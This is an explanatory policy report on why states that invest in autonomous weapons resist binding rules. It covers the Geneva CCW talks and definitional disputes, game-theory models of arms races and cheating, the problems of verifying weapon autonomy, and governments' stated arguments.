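# Why states investing in military autonomy resist binding rules, and how the "Oppenheimer moment" argument has been used

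## Autonomous weapons and the attempt to regulate them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons have existed for decades, mostly as guns and missiles that defend ships and bases against incoming fire. Cheap drones, better sensors and artificial intelligence have since made it practical to build weapons that go out and look for targets, including people.

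Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties, to discuss whether autonomous weapons need new international law. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support negotiating binding rules or are open to it. The United States and Russia, which both have the technology, are among the states that have resisted a treaty. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Some supporters of a treaty call the present an "Oppenheimer moment", after J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. They mean that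 governments face a choice like the one they faced in 1945.

### One engagement, from launch to strike

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to stop tanks from crossing a valley. Before launch, an officer decides where the drone may fly, for how long, and what it is meant to attack. Once it is in the air, a person or a machine must detect objects on the ground, tell the tanks from the tractors, pick one tank to attack, choose the moment, and steer the drone into it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes an engagement as a sequence of steps like these, which soldiers call a "kill chain". The US military automated more of the steps as technology improved, and eventually fielded some weapons that could perform all of them.

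A weapon can therefore be automatic at one step and manual at the next. Four systems now in use divide the work differently.

| System | Finds and identifies targets | Selects the target | Steers to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Pilot, through a camera | Pilot | Pilot |
| Drone that homes in by itself | Operator, through a camera | Operator | Machine |
| Target-recommendation system | Machine | Person, from the machine's suggestions | Depends on the weapon the person then orders |
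| Loitering munition that searches an area | Machine | Machine | Machine |

The operator of a homing drone marks a tank on a screen, and software follows it for the last part of the flight, when jamming may have cut the radio link. American policy classes such a weapon as semi-autonomous, meaning that it attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) places "fire and forget" guided missiles in the same category.

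A loitering munition circles over an area until its sensor detects something that matches its instructions, then dives on it. The usual example is Israel's Harpy, which searches for radar signals. The last human decision is to launch it, and nobody may know then which radar it will hit or whether it will find one. The Harpy's manufacturer has maintained that a person is always involved in acquiring targets, but it described the weapon in promotional material as operating autonomously.

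The target-recommendation system is harder to classify because it is not a weapon. It sifts drone video, intercepted signals and other data and proposes targets, which a person accepts or rejects before a weapon attacks them. Because a human formally makes the selection, most definitions of an autonomous weapon exclude these systems. But the person chooses only from the software's proposals, and an officer with a long list and little time may do no more than confirm them. The table records who takes each step but not how much thought they give it.

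The legal debate centers on target selection. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) describes the capacity to select a target without human intervention as the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon.

A second concept, human control, is broadly the requirement that people keep meaningful influence over when, where and against what a weapon uses force. In a common shorthand, a human is "in the loop" if the weapon waits for a person's order to attack, "on the loop" if a person supervises and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if neither is true. The shorthand leaves out control that people exercise beforehand by restricting the area, duration or type of target. Governments disagree about how far such advance limits are sufficient. Türkiye told the other CCW parties in September 2026 that references to control should not be read as requiring constant direct control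 at every phase of a weapon's use. US policy avoids the word "control" and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) lists human control and the definition of the weapons as key points of disagreement in the talks.

### Why states dispute the definition

The definition of an autonomous weapon determines which existing weapons a rule would cover. The United Kingdom has at times reserved the term for systems with something like human-level cognition, while France has applied it to weapons that can change their own rules of operation. No army fields a weapon with human-level cognition, so a state could accept a ban on such weapons without giving anything up. The ban would exempt the Harpy and nearly every other weapon in service.

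A broad definition would cover too many weapons. If it includes every weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action, it covers the radar-guided guns that have protected warships since the 1970s and, on some readings, land mines. By 2015 at least 30 countries had defensive systems with a mode in which the machine fires and a human only supervises, because incoming missiles leave too little time for a person to approve each shot. Few governments would give those systems up, so a ban using the broad definition would need exceptions, which negotiators would then have to argue over.

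In the Geneva negotiations, a single verb can change which weapons a definition covers. The Group of Governmental Experts, which the CCW parties set up to discuss autonomous weapons, worked from a text that its chair revised after each round. In September 2025 the draft referred to weapons that can "select and engage" a target, and delegates spent much of the week debating whether to add "identify", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. By December the draft included all three verbs, as CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) records. The extra verb narrows the definition, since a weapon can fall outside it if a human performs any one of the three tasks. The December draft also keeps a system within the definition even if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. Without that provision, almost any weapon could be excluded, because a person always specifies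 what it should look for.

The Group agreed on a final version on 4 September 2026. It covers a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. Shortly before the adoption, the chair said he understood the test to be what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to an unofficial, software-generated United Nations transcript. The Group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function but had not adopted them.

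He also distinguished weapons by the instructions they receive. A weapon can fall outside the definition if the people planning the attack have themselves identified the formation it is sent against, such as "those six tanks at the bridge" in the valley. It falls inside if they give it a category, such as "any tank you find", and it selects which objects in that category to attack.

The definition is still not settled. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that the wording may now be too broad. Modern forces link many sensors and computers to many weapons, and the links change during a battle. Read literally, the definition could cover a sensor merely because it might feed data to an autonomous weapon, and states might then have to review the sensor as the law of war requires for new weapons. Sari doubts that delegates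 have made clear whether they intended this. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the definition is descriptive and does not prejudge later ones. States can reopen the question whenever they start to write rules.

### Kinds of rule, and the consensus requirement

Autonomous weapons are already subject to international humanitarian law, the general law of armed conflict. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. The dispute is over whether states should add rules specific to autonomous weapons, and in what form.

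A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and so does a protocol, which is a treaty attached to an existing agreement. The CCW contains general provisions, while its separate protocols restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each party chooses which protocols to accept, but must accept at least two when it joins. Argentina and 13 others submitted a draft "Protocol VI" on autonomous weapons, which is included in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

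A political declaration is a public promise without legal force, though a government that breaks it may damage its reputation. The United States launched one in 2023 on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. UN General Assembly resolutions on weapons are also non-binding recommendations.

National policy binds only the government that issues it, and that government can change it without anyone else's agreement. The best-known example is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which CNAS (2023) published with commentary. It covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and requires senior officials to review certain kinds before the military develops and fields them. People sometimes mistake the directive for a ban on autonomous weapons.

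Diplomats often speak of an "instrument", which can be a binding or non-binding text. The word is useful to them because states can work on an instrument for years without agreeing whether it will be binding.

The CCW parties decide by consensus, which means a proposal passes without a vote if no party objects. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) notes that this holds for any decision, and the experts' group works under the same rule. In effect, each of the 128 parties can veto both the final text and the mandate to begin negotiating one. A government that does not want a treaty therefore never has to defend a position on its contents, because it can object to the mandate or to a single term in it. In November 2026, after some countries objected to the word "negotiate", the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

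One likely reason states block a protocol they are free not to join is that it would shape expectations even for outsiders, who would have to explain why they use a weapon that many other states have renounced. Supporters of a treaty can avoid the veto by going to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, or to a separate conference of willing states, which produced the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. They would probably have to proceed without the countries that are buying the most autonomous weapons, and most supporters have so far preferred to keep those countries in the negotiations.

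### Timeline, 2013–2026

The entries on the early meetings follow Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

- **2013:** Non-governmental organisations launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the CCW parties agree to hold informal talks.
- **2014–2016:** Experts meet informally three times.
- **2016:** The CCW's Fifth Review Conference creates the Group of Governmental Experts, which first meets in 2017.
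- **2019:** The Group agrees on a set of non-binding guiding principles.
- **December 2021:** The Sixth Review Conference ends without progress; The Japan Times (2021) reports that Japan, the United States and others blocked moves towards binding measures.
- **November 2023:** The CCW parties ask the Group to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding its legal form.
- **April 2024:** Austria hosts a conference in Vienna, outside the CCW, at which its foreign minister speaks of an "Oppenheimer moment".
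- **Late 2025:** At the United Nations, 156 states back a resolution urging the CCW parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation", by the account of Stop Killer Robots (2025).
- **September 2026:** The Group adopts its elements by consensus.
- **November 2026:** The Seventh Review Conference gives the Group two more years and leaves the legal form open.

### What the evidence has to answer

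Commentators often describe military AI as an arms race. In the strict sense, an arms race occurs when rivals arm faster than they otherwise would because of each other's programmes. Simultaneous buying does not prove one, since several governments may order drones in the same year because drones have become cheap or because they all watched the war in Ukraine.

An arms race can start even if no state wants to attack, because one state's defensive arming can make another less safe and lead it to arm too. Scholars call this the security dilemma. For example, a country might buy autonomous interceptors to protect its cities. Its neighbour's missiles would then lose their value as a deterrent, and the neighbour could not inspect the interceptors' software to learn what else it might do, so it would arm in response.

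Those who want a treaty soon are asking for an early restraint norm, in which states adopt a rule or shared expectation against a weapon before or soon after its first use. Whether it is still early enough depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. It is too late for ship-defence guns and the Harpy, which have been in use for years, but perhaps not for weapons that pick out individual people.

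Three questions remain. Why do states that invest in military autonomy resist binding rules, and are their stated reasons sound? Is the present enough like 1945 for the nuclear comparison to guide policy? Have early limits on a weapon changed what states later built and used, or have states mostly accepted limits on weapons they were willing to do without?

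## What formal models say about racing and arms control

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Political scientists and economists use it to work out when rival states would build a weapon and when they would hold back. Their models leave out almost everything about real governments but make it easy to see which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

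### Two states, two options

In this model, two rival states each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to "build" (field weapons that select their own targets) or "restrain" (keep a person selecting the targets). The table shows how much state A values each outcome, and state B's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 | 0 |
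| A builds | 3 | 2 |

State A does best if both states hold back, since they save money and avoid the risks of the new weapons. It does worst if it holds back alone and faces weapons it lacks. Building the weapons alone gives it a military advantage, but in this version this is worth a little less than mutual restraint.

If A is sure that B will restrain, it should restrain too, because that gives it 4 instead of 3. If A is sure that B will build, it should build, because that gives it 2 instead of 0. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average and building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so restraint is better when p is above 2/3. A government that would most like both sides to restrain will therefore still build if it puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 60 percent. Game theorists call this a trust game or a stag hunt.

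If the value of building alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If B shows restraint, A gets 5 by building and 4 by showing restraint. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 0 by showing restraint. A therefore does better by building, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both build and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 4 they would get from mutual restraint. Reassurance does not help, because even a government certain of its rival's restraint would build.

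If building alone is worth 3.5, A must be 80 percent sure that B will restrain itself before A does the same. At 4 or more, building is at least as good for A even if it is certain of B's restraint.

The disagreement about autonomous weapons is largely about this one number. A government that expects machines to win battles by reacting faster than people will set it high, while someone who expects unreliable weapons or a short lead will set it lower. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer, who favour a ban, doubt that even technically advanced states could keep their lead for long, because autonomy is mostly software, which rivals can copy or steal. If they are right, a state that builds alone will soon be in the bottom right corner of the table, where both have built.

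### How recent models choose the payoffs

Several recent papers assume a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test questions for AI models, includes one in which the defence minister of a mid-sized state must decide whether to limit lethal autonomous weapons or accelerate their development. *GT-HarmBench* assigns this question the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma to test what AI models choose, so it offers no evidence about the payoffs real states face.

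*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the same structure in a formula that defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses to make its systems safer falls behind and scores lower, whatever the rival does. But the formula has no term for accidents, so it leaves out the safety benefit of pausing. The conclusion that states will race therefore follows from how the paper defines security.

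*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability. Pausing is safe, while racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that harms both. If the states are nearly level and the winner takes everything, each fears defeat more than catastrophe, and both race. As the expected harm from catastrophe rises, the situation can become the trust game, and if the expected harm is high enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses but the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Two of the seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but readers can check the result by changing the model's inputs.

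The result applies only partly to weapons. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states pause because a disaster could outweigh anything they might win. An autonomous weapon that malfunctions would mostly harm the army using it and the people nearby. States would have the same reason for restraint only if the weapons threatened both of them at once, for instance by starting a war that neither wanted.

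None of these models measures what governments want. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, and they vary the other values to see what changes. An observer cannot infer the payoffs from a government's behaviour either, because "both build" is a stable outcome in both the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. Two states that are both buying autonomous weapons might be in either game. If each could convince the other that it would stop, they would both stop in the trust game but carry on in the prisoner's dilemma.

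Convincing a rival is difficult even in the trust game. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies a state that is about to gain a decisive lead in AI. The state knows whether it would use that lead to violate its rival's sovereignty, but the rival does not. A promise alone is of little use, since a state with bad intentions would make the same promise. The leading state has to do something that would harm its own interests if it later exploited its lead.

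### Racing and carelessness

A state that decides to build autonomous weapons must also decide how long to test them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice for teams racing to build the first transformative AI, and suggests that the model also applies to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then picks a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

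When µ and enmity are both 1 and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, two teams that are alike each win half the time. If one team lowers its safety level, s, by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point, and each extra win is worth s. But the cut also adds a point of disaster risk in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s is 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

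If both capabilities are instead public, the stronger team can win only by staying fast enough that the weaker one has no reason to cut corners to overtake it. The highest safety level that allows this is equal to the stronger team's lead. Capabilities are random numbers from 0 to 1, so the average lead, and therefore the average safety level, is 1/3. The risk of disaster rises to 67 percent.

The formulas in the paper give these risks for two teams when µ is 1:

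| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information about capabilities increases the danger. In the table, the risk is lower when teams know nothing about capabilities than when they have partial or full knowledge. Whether partial or full knowledge is safer depends on enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, full knowledge is safer. Reducing enmity lowers the risk at every level of knowledge, and eliminates it when teams know nothing. Adding teams usually increases the risk. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the risk is 80 percent.

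This is awkward for arms control, because inspections would tell rivals how close they are. However, the model doesn't include a treaty, and its information is about rivals' capabilities, whereas inspectors would mainly report whether a rival is complying. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy undermines the trust an agreement needs. The model assumes a single winner, which fits weapons badly because many armies can field similar drones. The pressure to shorten testing when a competitor is close behind probably does apply to weapons.

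More recent work deals with how quickly rivals learn of each other's progress. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms share a risk of disaster, and each sees what the others have developed internally only after a delay. The paper also discusses a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms watch each other's progress and neither can restart once it has stopped, so the outcome depends a good deal on how fast each can monitor the other.

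### Machine speed in a crisis

Altmann and Sauer describe how autonomous weapons might start a war that neither side wanted. During a crisis, two hostile forces deploy swarms of autonomous drones close to each other, in an encounter that neither could rehearse beforehand. The software on each side has to react in a fraction of a second, without waiting for a person to judge whether the other side is attacking, because the enemy may destroy a swarm that reacts too late. At that speed, it might mistake a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket. One swarm fires, the other responds, and the fighting spreads before anyone understands why.

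Altmann and Sauer offer the stock market as a precedent. On 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs played an essential part in a "flash crash" of share prices in New York, and automatic "circuit breakers" then suspended trading. An exchange can do this because it has authority over everyone who trades there, but no such authority exists between hostile states. In several Cold War false alarms, people were the safeguard. Missiles would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and the people on duty used that time to find out that no attack was under way.

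They also see new reasons to attack deliberately. Drones are cheap and put no pilots at risk, and a swarm is hard to stop, so striking first looks more attractive. A swarm might even attack a nuclear force's radars and launchers. That prospect can make a rival nervous even if the attacker has little confidence that it would work.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, examined the same danger in a 2019 article. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* outlines his argument, which is based on two features of autonomous weapons, their greater speed and the reduced human control over battlefield choices. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his observation that a country fighting at machine speed can win sooner but also lose sooner. A government that fears a sudden defeat has a reason to shoot first, or to let local commanders act without asking.

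In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz writes that nobody yet has the evidence to test how AI affects the stability of nuclear deterrence. He gives good reasons to doubt many of the alarming scenarios. They often require armies to act against their own interests, since commanders want weapons that work and leaders dislike giving up control over whether a conflict escalates. Faster computers might also give people more time to think by detecting a missile launch sooner. An attacker targeting nuclear forces would have to track many mobile launchers at once and hit them before they moved. In his account, how secure a country already feels matters more than the technology, and he expects governments to take the most dangerous risks with AI when they doubt that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike.

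Altmann and Sauer accept that the escalation they fear would occur only if both sides had autonomous weapons. They also mention that the risk of these weapons firing on their own side gives armies a reason to keep people involved. The absence of pilots may discourage escalation as well as encourage it, since a government that loses a drone has no dead crew to avenge.

If the danger of a machine-speed war is real, it changes only the "both build" outcome in the table, making it worse. Suppose that outcome falls from 2 to 1. In the trust game, A then needs to be only 50 percent sure that B will restrain, down from 67 percent, before it restrains too. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state still builds, since 1 is better than 0. If the outcome falls to −1 there, a state would rather be the only one without the weapons than have both sides field them. Each would then want to build only if the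 other did not, which game theorists call "chicken". Mutual restraint is still unstable, because each state can gain by being the only one that builds. Fear of a machine-speed war therefore strengthens the case for restraint most where states had little to gain from building alone.

### When cheating pays

Suppose the two governments do prefer mutual restraint and sign a treaty. Either might still break it in secret. Say that a violation leaves the violator 4 units better off if it goes unnoticed and 6 units worse off if the other side detects it, perhaps because the other side then arms or imposes sanctions. If the chance of detection is q, the expected gain is 4(1 − q) − 6q, or 4 − 10q, so a government expects to gain from cheating when q is below 0.4.

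In this example, a 40 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. The threshold is the gain from cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the penalty, so it rises if the violation is more valuable or the penalty smaller. If the penalty is only 1, the threshold rises to 80 percent. NIPP (2026), a US think tank sceptical of arms control, contends that punishment is often weak. It says Washington has tended to overlook other countries' violations to protect the arms control process, and has kept to agreements long after its opponents stopped. Better inspections would not solve that problem, because governments would already know about the violations and do little about them.

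### Why autonomy is hard to verify

The drone from the valley could have the same airframe, camera and warhead whether it homes in on a tank its operator has marked or chooses the tank itself. Someone watching either strike might see the same thing, a drone with no working radio link hitting a tank.

Counting or photographing weapons does not show whether they are autonomous or remotely operated, because the difference lies in the software. Altmann and Sauer suggest it might be a single checkbox on the operator's screen. They doubt any state would let foreigners inspect its weapons' software. Even if one did, its soldiers could change the software back within minutes of the inspectors leaving.

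Outsiders also learn little from the supply chain. Nuclear weapons require special materials and large plants that outsiders can look for, but a country can buy many of the parts for an autonomous drone from civilian suppliers. Altmann and Sauer give the example of lidar, the laser sensors that help self-driving cars detect their surroundings. By 2017, its price had dropped from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the resulting dilemma for states, which may want to limit a technology's military use but do not want to give up its civilian benefits.

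The definition that the Group of Governmental Experts adopted in September 2026 would also make a ban harder to verify, because it depends on what a weapon can do. Inspectors would have to establish a weapon's capabilities, including in modes its owner says it never uses. If a treaty instead restricted how armies use the weapons, inspectors would have a narrower question to answer, but they would have to answer it after the weapons had been used.

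Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that the central problem is having nothing to measure. Nuclear inspectors could check physical quantities against agreed standards, but researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet show what a system will do with evidence that all experts would accept.

### The transparency problem

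States could in principle overcome all this with sufficiently thorough inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why they usually refuse. Their model has one state that might arm and another that wants to make sure it does not. The two can save the cost of an arms race or a war if the first state forgoes the weapon and the second rewards it with better terms on whatever they are disputing. The deal has to meet two requirements:

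- **Transparency:** The inspecting state must be likely enough to notice cheating that the other state does not try it.
- **Security:** The inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned to attack or out-arm the other.

The faster a state could arm, the more transparency a deal needs. To illustrate with invented values, suppose the reward for compliance is worth 10, the new weapon is worth 30, and each attempt to acquire it costs 1. Suppose also that a state that cheats loses the reward if the other side detects the attempt or if the weapon appears. Without the model's discount on future gains, an 11 percent chance of detection is enough to deter an attempt that has a 10 percent chance of success before the next check. If the chance of success is 30 percent, the chance of detection must be 71 percent. An army that can convert its drones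 with a software update has a chance of success closer to 30 percent than to 10, and possibly higher than 30.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed no other secrets, however tempting the weapon and however quickly one of them could build it. They would need only to increase inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile, and both would save the cost of arming. Distrust and the attraction of a weapon are therefore not enough to prevent an agreement in this model unless inspections would also expose other secrets.

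Iraq before the 2003 war is their clearest case. It had suspended its programmes to make weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It had no such weapons left, yet it obstructed inspectors. To be sure that no work was continuing, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that had hidden the weapons. That office also ran his personal security, the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. In recordings of his meetings that American forces later captured, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign that he had something to hide.

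Arms control between the world wars offers a closer parallel to drones. The great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the shipyards, so the treaties did not need inspections. They never agreed on limits for aircraft. British officials noted "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation", and factories that made one kind of aircraft could soon make the other. Inspectors could have told the two kinds apart, but Britain did not want foreigners to find out how few military supplies it had.

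Autonomous weapons look much more like the aircraft in that comparison than the battleships, and inspecting them may expose greater secrets. An inspector who could read a drone's targeting software would learn how it recognises a tank, and therefore how to disguise a tank from it.

It is less certain how well the theory explains arms control in general. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But they chose the cases for their variety, and three settings cannot establish how often the problem decides the outcome. A government that wants a weapon can also complain about intrusive inspections, so a refusal on its own is weak evidence for the theory. Coe and Vaynman used cabinet papers and captured tapes to distinguish these motives, but historians do not yet have comparable records for the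 talks on autonomous weapons. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives more weight to domestic politics. According to New Books Network, she finds that a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman mention three things that could ease the problem. A trusted third party could inspect a state and report only whether it is complying. Better sensors could let states watch each other from a distance, as satellites did in the Cold War, though this would help least with military autonomy because satellites can't detect which software a drone is running. And open societies should find it easier to reach agreements with each other, because outsiders can already learn a lot about them.

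### Proposals for verifying limits

Altmann and Sauer propose checking a weapon's records instead of its software. A treaty would require every relevant weapon to carry a "glass box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, that stores the data passing between the weapon and its operators. If a state suspected that another state's weapon had selected a target by itself, it could ask for the records of the attack, and the accused state would give them to an international body in encrypted form.

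The scheme avoids the problem of updates because it depends on how the weapon behaved during the attack. It also reveals less than an inspection of the software would. But someone first has to suspect a violation, and autonomous strikes can look like any others. Many of these weapons also destroy themselves on impact, so they would have to transmit their records beforehand, which jamming could prevent. States may also hesitate to accuse each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site, and that none has ever taken place.

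Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest building the check into AI chips by adding a second processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip has done and will do. It could, for example, confirm that a drone keeps a person in the loop. A tamper-resistant casing would protect the processor, which would disable itself if someone tried to open the casing. Two states that distrust each other could each supply a processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors agreed.

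An international body would also closely examine randomly chosen finished devices. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one in every thousand would give it a 63 percent chance of discovering a batch of 1,000 doctored chips. By the same formula, its chance of discovering a batch of 500 would be about 39 percent, just under the 40 percent threshold in the cheating example. For the large AI systems that the two authors mainly have in mind, 500 chips may not matter much, but a drone might need only one, so 500 could equip 500 illegal weapons. Aarne and Petrie also expect small amounts of unregistered computing power to remain available outside their system.

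Most other proposals share this focus on large systems. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that verifying limits on AI, especially AI whose development takes thousands of specialised chips, could become about as manageable as verifying past nuclear limits if governments prepare well in advance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how the United States and China could check each other's most advanced general-purpose systems and leaves autonomous weapons to other researchers. The focus on hardware is understandable because software spreads easily and escapes monitoring, as *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes, though the workshop's participants doubted that hardware controls would be enough either. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to cover very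 large numbers of small computers, whereas these proposals were mostly designed for small numbers of large systems.

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, but they say states can use confidence-building measures in the meantime. These measures, such as regular talks and exchanges of information, aim to prevent misunderstandings without limiting weapons. Horowitz suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which states would share information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning.

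An agreement to make accidents less likely when both sides have the weapons needs little verification, so it is easier to reach than a ban. It could either strengthen or weaken restraint. Fewer accidents would make it less frightening for both sides to build the weapons, so in the trust game each state would need more confidence in the other before holding back. But regular contact might supply some of that confidence.

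## The reasons governments give

Seven arguments recur in the Geneva working papers, UN speeches and national strategies of governments that resist a treaty on autonomous weapons. These governments argue that rivals will build the weapons regardless, that combat is becoming too fast for human decisions, and that jamming cuts drones off from their operators. They also say that machines can replace scarce soldiers and costly equipment, and that autonomy can spare civilians. Their objections to a treaty itself are that existing law is enough, and that it is too early to define the weapons and a ban would hamper civilian technology.

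Few governments give all seven reasons. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reports that the US position hardened during 2026. The US wants something closer to guidelines than a treaty because it holds that international humanitarian law already governs how armies fight, and Russia, India and Türkiye agree. The table's sources for the other states are mainly papers and statements from 2015 to 2024.

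| State | Position on new binding rules | Arguments it has used most |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed, prefers guidelines | Rivals, speed, precision, existing law |
| Russia | Opposed | Existing law, definitions, civilian technology |
| India | Opposed for now | Existing law, definitions |
| Türkiye | Opposed | Existing law, definitions |
| Israel | Opposed | Precision, existing law |
| South Korea | Has backed articles based on existing law | Shortage of soldiers, civilian technology |
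| United Kingdom | Has preferred non-binding guidance | Existing law |
| France, Germany | Ban weapons outside human control, regulate the rest | Military value of partial autonomy |
| Ukraine | Has put wartime needs first | Jamming, a rival already at war with it |
| China | Ban a narrowly defined class | Definitions |

France and Germany proposed their two-part scheme in 2022 with several other European states. The scope of its ban depends on what counts as outside human control. Under France's narrow definition, the ban would probably cover no weapon now in service.

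### Rivals will build regardless

President Donald Trump made this argument in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, a 5 June 2026 order to speed up the military use of AI. He wrote that America's competitors had kept deploying autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", and that his administration would secure a lasting advantage over all of them. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, made the point more mildly in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying US policy must account for what adversaries will bring to the battlefield. According to the Congressional Research Service, some senior defence leaders have said the United States may be compelled to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Ukraine can make the argument more forcefully than any other state because Russia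 has already invaded it.

The argument's weakness is that it describes what rivals would do without a treaty, and a treaty is meant to change that. The United States and Russia both oppose one, so each can point to the other's refusal as proof that restraint would be one-sided. A government that objected only to going first could ask for a clause that delays the obligations until its rivals have joined. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, for example, cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. But a single holdout can block such a treaty indefinitely, and the test ban is still not in force.

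A clause of that kind would not help against cheating, which is hard to detect when a drone's software determines whether it complies. The argument that rivals would cheat undetected is much harder to answer, but it concerns verification, and governments that simply predict what their rivals will do have not made it.

The prediction is also less certain than it sounds. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges the Pentagon to start experimenting because Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Earlier, the paper says that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself, and that Russia has come closest with one called the V2U. Both statements can be true if a "fully autonomous" system need not do everything by itself. But a minister who read only the first would conclude that the race was already lost, even though the second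 suggests there may still be time for a rule.

### Combat is becoming too fast for people

Ship-defence guns are the clearest case, and American policy already allows for them. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, exempts some supervised weapons from its senior-level review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and fire at objects rather than people. A treaty could contain a similar exemption.

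American commanders now make a broader claim, that AI speeds up the work of finding targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that AI tools do in seconds what used to take hours or days, and that humans will always make the final decision to shoot. It also describes a US Army corps that used the Maven Smart System, the military's main targeting software, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Joseph Votel, a retired general who ran US operations in the Middle East, told Task & Purpose that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts.

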